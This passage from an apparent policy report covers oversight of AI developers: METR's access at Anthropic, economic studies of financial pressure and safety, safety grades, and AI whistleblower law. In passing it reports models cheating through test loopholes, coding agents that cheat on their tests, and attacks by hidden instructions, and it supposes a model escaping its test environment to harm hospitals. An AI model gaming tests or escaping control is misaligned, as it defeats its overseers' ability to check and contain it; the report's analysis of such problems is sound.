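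The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further, limited check. It receives the risk reports and must approve any that rely heavily on competitors' behaviour, but Anthropic's board needs only to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The Trust can therefore block an exception to the rules more easily than a change to them, unless it is willing to use its power over the board's membership.

### What METR may see

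Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

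Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The exclusion of architecture is the most important of the three because architecture can affect safety directly. OpenAI's Astra writes down less of its reasoning because of its design, and an evaluator who couldn't learn about such a design would have trouble judging how much of a model's reasoning the monitors miss. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It says it will generally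 try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Clubic also reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic also wrote the policy that METR's work helps outsiders to judge.

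In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Under version 3.0, a model's ability to accelerate AI research determines whether it is "highly capable" and so whether Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question its own researchers found uncertain.

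## Studies across many firms: financial pressure and safety

The firms in the earlier sections drew attention because something went wrong or an employee complained, so they are a poor sample for judging whether financial pressure usually makes companies less safe. Economists have tested this on thousands of ordinary workplaces. Companies don't generally track safety spending, as Cohn and Wardlaw note in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), so researchers can rarely observe it directly. Instead, they compare firms' finances with their accident records and infer how safety spending changed.

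### Debt, cash and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched American government injury records with the accounts of 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. Each of their 43,721 records covers one workplace in one year. Their main test compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between workplaces, such as the type of plant. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), the next year's injury rate was higher by 5.6% of the average. At the average rate, a workplace of average size (353 employees) would have about 15 injuries a year, so the extra debt would add slightly less than one.

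Future debt had no link with current injuries, which is evidence that the injuries did not cause the borrowing. But poor managers might both run up debts and neglect their workers. The researchers therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
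- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- Swings in oil prices changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

Injuries generally fell at companies that received more cash and rose at companies that ran short of it, especially if they had a lot of debt. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8% to 12%.

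Each test has weaknesses. The oil test, for instance, covered only 19 affected companies. But a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated situations, so the tests together make a good case that a shortage of money harms safety. Cohn and Wardlaw warn that the link with debt is not, by itself, strong evidence of cause and effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds support from companies that broke the terms of their loans. Their lenders then gained more control and pressed for lower costs, and workplace safety got worse.

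An earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. However, violations are a different measure from injuries, and a company can cut training or supervision without breaking a rule.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is roughly the share of revenue left after operating costs. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the general improvement in safety over time. Her estimate for an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was:

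change in accident rate ≈ −0.969 × 0.076 = −7.4%

At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of about 15% to a rise of less than 1%. But the estimated effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself, so differences between well-run and badly run airlines don't fully explain the pattern.

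Rose found the strongest link at the smaller airlines and no clear effect at the largest. She suggested that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that the FAA may supervise them more closely. Either explanation is a reason not to apply her average result to a company as big as Google.

Rose also looked at reported incidents, which are hazardous events that don't result in an accident. Small and medium-sized airlines reported fewer incidents when profits were higher, but the largest airlines reported more. An airline with more money may have more incidents or be better at reporting them. The rise in reports at Boeing is ambiguous in the same way.

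### Pressure from a target

Even a profitable company can be under financial pressure to meet a forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that met or just beat forecasts, according to the researchers' summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

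Injuries peaked at companies that only just met their forecasts, which fits better with managers doing whatever they could to meet the forecast than with bad management alone. If bad management were the only cause, companies that missed their forecasts should have had the worst record. Among the companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and where each worker produced more. Caskey and Ozel did not observe any manager cutting safety to meet a forecast, and these companies may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

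The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and among companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, managers have more reason to notice the cost of an injury. The calculation in the first section predicts this pattern for a firm that bears a larger share of the damage.

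Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes an analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. This complicates Rose's finding, because by this measure an airline doing very badly can be safer than one that has almost reached its goal.

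### When output is worth more

Metal mines make it possible to study the effect of a shortage of money separately from the incentive to produce more. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more cash for safety, but it also loses more in sales for every hour it stops for repairs. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that price rises in American metal mining substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules. They also found that extra cash reduced injuries when the value of a mine's output had not risen.

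Both kinds of pressure therefore matter, and in a boom the pressure from more valuable output outweighed the safety benefit of having more money. The leading AI developers in 2026 were more like a mine in a boom than a company short of cash. They had plenty of money, so they stood to lose mainly sales and the lead they might have gained if they paused. Extra funding would not remove that pressure, and could add to it if investors expect faster growth in return.

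### Owners, analysts and buyouts

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after private-equity buyouts, even though the new owners usually load the company with debt and look for savings, which would seem likely to increase injuries. They traced 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed American companies that private-equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with similar workplaces in the same industries. Between the four years before a buyout and the four years after, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%.

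Surprise inspections also found fewer violations after buyouts, which makes it less likely that the drop in reported injuries came from underreporting. Job cuts were concentrated at workplaces with few injuries, so the new owners did not simply close the most dangerous sites. Executives credited closer monitoring at all levels and a return to the company's main business.

Injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more debt, though the estimate is rough. This agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier paper. Debt seems to have increased injuries, but better management seems to have reduced them by more. However, private-equity firms may pick companies that were about to improve anyway.

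Buyouts also take a company off the stock market, so its managers no longer face quarterly forecasts. Injuries fell more after buyouts of companies that many analysts had followed and that had short-term shareholders, which suggests but doesn't prove that market pressure had contributed to injuries. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines deteriorated sharply under publicly listed owners, mostly in the mines whose productivity rose the most. However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies with more analysts, whose presence also made managers more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may discourage neglect in general but still tempt managers to cut corners when they can barely meet a forecast.

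These findings became more relevant to AI in late 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Miners and software researchers face different hazards, so the coal findings are at most a reason to watch what Anthropic does when a safety delay could hurt its quarterly results.

### What inspections achieved

If companies underspend on safety, forcing them to spend more should reduce injuries, but it could also hurt their business. California randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no change in jobs, sales, credit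 ratings or the chance of staying in business.

The inspections were random, but the researchers did not have the full list from which California had drawn its sample, so they picked the comparison group by industry, region and size rather than at random. For that reason, the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

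The same team later studied a true lottery that OSHA used to pick inspection targets from 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers again found no significant effect on business.

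The larger trial is the better guide to the size of the benefit, though it covered a different programme and counted only injuries that kept people off work. In 2012 Levine told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which now looks optimistic. Even so, the smaller effect could justify the expense. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, so OSHA spent about $4,250 for each injury prevented. Estimates of the extra pay that workers require to accept the risk of one injury range from $20,000 to $70,000. The $4,250 excludes what companies spent on complying, but crippling compliance costs should have shown up in sales or closures.

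### Why injury studies say little about catastrophes

These studies work because ordinary injuries are common. Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had about four a year for every 100 workers. Even airline crashes are almost too rare to study this way. The airlines in Rose's study averaged one fatal accident every six years, so she relied mainly on a count that included non-fatal accidents.

Suppose that half of all companies in an industry have cut their safety spending and face a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, while the rest face 1%. A researcher observes N company-years in each group. The expected difference is 0.01 × N catastrophes, and the random variation in that difference is about √(0.03 × N). For the difference to be twice the random variation, N has to satisfy:

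0.01 × N = 2 × √(0.03 × N), so N = 1,200

The researcher would need 2,400 company-years in total and would still miss the difference about half the time. Collecting that many from nine AI companies would take 267 years.

Injury data can help explain how financial pressure could lead to large accidents. Companies under such pressure seem to cut training, maintenance and supervision, and those cuts can allow large accidents as well as injuries. But the percentages from injury studies don't apply to large accidents, as BP's excellent injury rate before the Texas City explosion showed. Neglected process safety takes longer to show up than injuries do, so managers under pressure may cut protection against catastrophes more deeply than protection against everyday injuries. If they do, the injury studies understate the danger.

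### What AI companies disclose

Outsiders who want to compare AI developers' safety spending have only scattered figures, which measure different things.

| Company | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | More than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, over half of them full-time | How many can delay a product |
| Google | About 90 people in the responsibility team it planned to move in 2026 | Safety researchers in other teams |
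| OpenAI | Monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models | Compute for safety research and testing |
| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy in 2026 | Its permanent safety staff |

None of these figures is a safety budget, and it would be a mistake to conclude from them that Microsoft cares more than Google.

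Companies can easily stretch the category of "safety" because many kinds of work reduce some harm. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 10 study how to control highly capable AI, 20 test models for dangerous abilities, 30 build filters for offensive content and 60 protect the company against hackers. Depending on which groups it includes, the company can truthfully claim that 1%, 3%, 6% or 12% of its staff work on safety. It could move from the lowest figure to the highest without hiring anyone. Publishing the size of each group separately would make it harder to stretch the category.

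A prospectus for a share offering contains audited totals for items such as research, but accounting rules don't define safety spending, so any figure for it would depend on the company's own definition. A note on which teams and computing costs the figure covers would be more useful than the figure itself, because investors could then check whether safety spending fell in a bad year.

Research output is easier to count, because anyone can look up a company's papers. But a company may publish studies that its product teams ignore, or keep useful security work secret for good reasons. It may also suppress awkward results, as former Meta researchers alleged that Meta did.

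### Grades, frameworks and xAI

Several organisations grade AI companies instead. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company got better than a C− for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

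The grades combine published policies, test results and the experts' judgement, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. Several of the experts have campaigned or warned publicly about AI risk, so a panel less worried about AI might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The index doesn't measure headcount, money or compute, and its evidence predates the break-in at Hugging Face. Its comments on authority are still useful. The experts wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without executives' consent.

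Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, which set out their safety commitments in writing, on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field does not fully explain the low scores. The researchers assessed documents, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it works.

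xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contrasts with the developers at the top of the index. It dropped from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. It also found that xAI did not test how well its models could do AI research, and had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. Some of xAI's staff may do safety work that outsiders don't know about. But a company with a substantial team could probably improve its grade by describing the team in public, so the lack of evidence counts somewhat against xAI.

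Tests of finished models don't depend on what companies choose to disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheated by exploiting loopholes in 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two of Anthropic's models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. xAI also rated poorly in the index.

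Google's results are harder to explain. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash did even worse than Grok, at 62.8%, although Google DeepMind's overall grade was a C. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Results depend on the model and the hazard, so no single score can represent a company's safety effort. Such frequent faults also resemble workplace injuries more than explosions, and a low rate of them doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

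### Measuring the alignment tax

Safety work can also reduce a model's performance, and data on this loss are scarce too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes from recent research that improving safety can reduce accuracy, and that improving privacy can reduce fairness. It also notes that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. The experiments in the first section measured particular methods, so they don't show how much performance a commercial model loses to safety work.

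Measuring that tax requires comparing the model just before safety training with the model just after. Companies with closed models normally let outsiders use only the finished version, so the developer alone can make the comparison.

Small losses are also hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly before safety training and 78% of another 500 equally hard questions afterwards. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the drop. Distinguishing a two-point loss from chance would take more than 3,000 questions in each test. A finding of "no significant loss" on a short test is therefore weak evidence against a small loss, and a small measured loss may be only noise.

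Some safety work improves the product. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is dangerous, and it is also useless to a customer who wants working software. Anthropic therefore probably made its product better as well as safer when it repaired the training tasks that rewarded cheating. Resistance to hidden instructions also makes an agent more useful, because a business can't let an agent read its email if any stranger can take control of the agent. A company may also expect a loss from a safety change and find none, as Facebook did when it stopped giving weight to the angry emoji.

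Other safety work mostly burdens the company that does it. Filters against biological weapons sometimes block legitimate scientists, and few customers would pay extra for them. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up a cheaper design, as OpenAI's choice for Astra suggests. Isolating training computers from the internet slows researchers down, and customers never see the benefit.

A developer has commercial reasons to pay for reliability even if it doesn't worry about catastrophe. Its spending on protections that customers don't notice is therefore better evidence of how it treats safety than its total safety spending. These protections are also the ones managers can cut with the least immediate effect on sales.

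## Whistleblowing: what the law protects and what reports achieve

Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government agency. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that it is unclear whether American law would have stopped OpenAI from dismissing her for it. Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing, but never a general one for private companies. Most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, and letting a model practise hacking in a poorly sealed test environment can be dangerous without being illegal.

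A similar gap hindered Attaullah Baig's lawsuit over security at WhatsApp, because he had to rely on a law about fraud against investors. Federal civil servants, by contrast, may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law. New York gives private employees a similar right.

### Three sets of rules

California filled part of the gap in September 2025 by passing SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That June, an expert group convened by the governor had named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500m.

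The European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to cover breaches of its AI Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate, but Congress has not passed it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, and relatives who could suffer for the report | Current and former employees and contractors |
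| What they may report | Specified dangers to more than 50 people or $1bn of property; breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, and colleagues with power to act |
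| Burden of proof | The employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; the employer must then clearly prove that it would have done the same anyway | Once the employee shows a report and a later penalty, the employer must justify the penalty | The same two steps as in SB 53, taken from aviation law |
| Remedies | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Compensation and temporary court orders, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

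The burden of proof could decide many cases. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that her report was more likely than not a factor in her dismissal. The employer then needs "clear and convincing evidence" of a legitimate, independent reason, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. If a judge accepts that the report played some part, but thinks it 60% likely that the employer would have dismissed her anyway for breaking a rule, the employer loses, because a 60% likelihood is not clear and convincing. She would lose the same case if she had to prove that she would otherwise have kept her job. The rule suits disputes in which both explanations may be partly true, as they may be for OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

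### How much danger is enough

SB 53 protects reports of a danger only if the danger could arise from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A report that a model could help a human hacker steal $5bn would not be protected, because a person would be directing the model.

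The danger must also threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1bn of property, in a single incident. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, warns that employees will find this hard to calculate and may stay silent. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and an employee who had predicted it would probably have described a danger below the threshold. She could argue that the same weakness might lead to a far worse attack, but a court would have to agree.

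The right to report lawbreaking may therefore prove more useful. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and obliges the larger ones to follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee can report a breach of these duties to the authorities, so an engineer who sees her company skip a test it promised in its framework can report it without having to show that anyone might die.

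However, the company writes the framework and can change it without the state's permission, though it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises enforceable only while they remain in its framework, and Anthropic has already dropped its general promise to pause.

Whistleblower protection in European law also depends on a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes more of the relevant conduct illegal. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, so failing to deal with a known hazard can itself be a breach. Unlike California, the EU also protects whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI considers California's omission serious because both partners in a couple often work in AI around San Francisco. But the EU whistleblower directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it would probably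 do little for a researcher employed in California.

### A researcher reports a danger in California

A researcher who tests models for hacking ability at one of the larger developers would be a "covered employee" on almost any reading of SB 53. Coverage is less certain for someone who builds data centres or designs the product. Suppose the researcher finds that a model already in use inside the company can get out of its test environment and disable hospital computers, and she believes that more than 50 patients could die. To be protected, she needs reasonable cause for her belief, such as test results, but she doesn't have to be right.

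SB 53 protects the employee once she tells her manager, because he has authority over her. It would not protect her for telling only a friend on another team who had no power to investigate. She could also use the anonymous channel that larger developers must provide. The company would then have to update her monthly and share the reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any she accused.

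An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and punished her.

Suppose her manager does nothing and she writes to the state attorney general. SB 53 protects this report too, whether or not she went to her manager first. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop her from making it, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. If she had expected 20 deaths instead of more than 50, the law would protect her only if she had reason to believe the company had broken the law, for instance by publishing a false account of the risk.

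She then describes the problem to a researcher at METR or another private evaluator. The law does not protect this disclosure, even if the company hired the evaluator, because an evaluator is neither a public authority nor her superior. The company can treat the conversation as a breach of confidence unless it gave permission. A federal agency that tests models would probably count as a federal authority, but the UK AI Security Institute would not. The evaluator is not protected either if the company responds by ending the evaluator's contract.

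The third conversation also weakens her position on the first two. If the company dismisses her, she can still argue that her letter to the attorney general contributed. But the company can now give a separate reason, and it could win by proving that it dismisses everyone who shares secrets without permission. She would be much safer if she got written permission before speaking to the evaluator.

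If a whistleblower sues, a court can quickly order the company to stop the retaliation, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at only $10,000, compared with $1m for other breaches of SB 53. At its August 2026 revenue, OpenAI took in $10,000 in less than eight seconds. The lawsuit, the court order and the publicity would therefore worry a company more than the fine.

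*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualified for protection. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered contractors, and the final version cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10m to $1m. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could still argue that some contractors qualify. Companies often use contractors to attack models to find weaknesses, so many of the people likely to find a hazard can't be sure of their rights.

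### The federal bill in December 2026

The federal bill would protect the same researcher in more situations. Reporting a danger to 20 patients could be enough to qualify. The bill would also protect her if she were a contractor or if she took her concern to a member of Congress. Her employer could not make her sign away these rights or force her into private arbitration. If the Department of Labor had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The time limit is valuable because John Barnett's complaint against Boeing under the aviation law was still awaiting a judge's hearing about seven years after he filed it.

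The bill protects reports of a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger alone. It may therefore not cover a researcher who tells her manager about a hazard on the day she finds it, before the company has had time to respond. A court might well read the bill as covering her, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

The bill would not protect a disclosure to a private evaluator or a newspaper either. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. AIWI also proposes court orders against retaliation and a ban on contracts that discourage reporting, which would have covered agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024.

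In late September 2026 the bill's main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

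That bill faced an uncertain future after Democrats won both chambers in November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposal.

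A different federal proposal could weaken California's law. The draft Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections but would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the override covered SB 53, it could remove the duties whose breach Californian employees can now report. By November one of the draft's two authors, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking another bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

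### What happens to people who report

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what happened to 30 whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers and spent one and a half to three hours researching each. The cases came from 15 industries and included Barnett's. Where the sources left a fact unclear, they gave a range, counting the unclear cases first as "no" and then as "yes".

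| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had at least a partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Improved their career | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. Ed Pierson at Boeing and Shane Jones at Microsoft also reported internally before going outside. A company can often avoid an external report by dealing properly with the internal one.

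The sample probably exaggerates the risk of retaliation, because an employee who loses her job and goes to the press is more likely to be included than one whose manager fixes the problem. Suppose 1,000 employees report a hazard. Managers settle 900 of the reports quietly but punish 45 of the employees who made them. The other 100 cases become public, and 60 of those employees suffer retaliation. A study of the public cases would find a retaliation rate of 60%, although the rate among all 1,000 employees is 10.5%.

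Even so, potential whistleblowers hear mostly about the famous cases, and at least 43% of the people in the sample had feared retaliation. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) avoided part of the selection problem by starting from frauds instead of whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, they traced who exposed the frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than the SEC did. Most of the employees whose names became known said they had been fired, forced out or given lesser duties. These cases were also serious enough to become public, so they are a better guide to what happens after a major disclosure than after an ordinary complaint to a manager.

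### What reports achieve

Beri and Baker's lists contain only people who succeeded in exposing something, so they cannot be used to estimate how often whistleblowing works. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied ordinary internal reports, using records from a firm that runs reporting systems for employers. They found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for those they did face.

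Better-run companies may attract more reports, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits. But it is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. It also supports the more favourable reading of the rise in reports at Boeing in 2024.

A report to the government can help only if the government can act. The SEC can fine a company that deceives investors, and its whistleblower programme recovered more than $4bn in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a catastrophic risk involves no breach of the law. The state's emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. The hypothetical researcher could therefore report the risk correctly and keep her job, while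 the company carried on using the model.

The AI companies' own reporting channels therefore matter, because managers can stop a dangerous project even if it is legal. Anthropic's policy is the most specific of those described earlier, but it is designed for breaches of the company's own rules, whereas SB 53 requires a channel for catastrophic dangers as well. OpenAI has said it has an anonymous hotline, and Microsoft has said it has extended its whistleblowing policy to AI.

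These descriptions explain where an employee can send a concern, but not what is likely to happen next. A company could show that by publishing how many reports it receives, how many lead to a change, how long they take and how many of the employees who made them still work there a year later. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These will provide a first outside view, but won't include concerns that stayed inside a company.

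### Should whistleblowers be paid?

The SEC gives successful whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information produces. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, possibly with a higher percentage, because people who speak out may give up very lucrative careers. They cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim part of the money recovered.

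Rewards could also attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Its programme had 30 to 50 staff, so each would have had to handle between 500 and 830 tips a year. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance if few lead to penalties. They are right about the penalties, but staff still have to read the false tips, which could delay their response to an urgent warning about a model. An AI office would need enough technical staff to sort its reports quickly.

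Payment might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting, though the experiments conflict on this. The whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical study could expect 15–25% of the money recovered, yet they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People may flatter themselves in interviews, but the result gives little support to the idea that payment weakens moral motives.

A more practical problem is that small penalties limit the reward. Under SB 53 the largest fine is $1m per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the $1.7m of equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The Great American AI Act would allow penalties of up to $1m a day, so a breach that lasted 100 days could yield a $30m reward.

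But a whistleblower who is promised a share of the penalty gets nothing if no law has been broken. Such rewards would encourage people to report concealed incidents and false statements, but would not help a researcher worried about a dangerous experiment that is legal. They could also tempt a safety researcher to wait until a hazard became a punishable offence. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors might not need the same rewards, because they already have strong reasons to find wrongdoing. The same may be true of safety staff, so a fixed payment for prompt reporting might suit them better than a share of the fine.

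### Anonymity and secrets

Anonymity makes retaliation harder, but it is difficult to preserve in a small team. If a report mentions a test result that only six people have seen, the company can narrow its search to those six. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report, and that the law doesn't guarantee anonymity to people who contact the attorney general. Four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied sought anonymity, and two of those four were later exposed.

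An anonymous reporter may also find retaliation harder to prove. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision, which is difficult if her managers can claim they didn't know she made it. Meta used this defence against Baig. One solution would be for the reporter to give her name to a lawyer or regulator, who could keep it secret and later confirm when she reported.

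Companies can reasonably object that wider protection would spread secrets useful to competitors and hackers. This is a good argument against protecting every disclosure to the press, but a much weaker one against protecting reports to the government, which can keep them confidential. California exempts such reports from its public-records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on.

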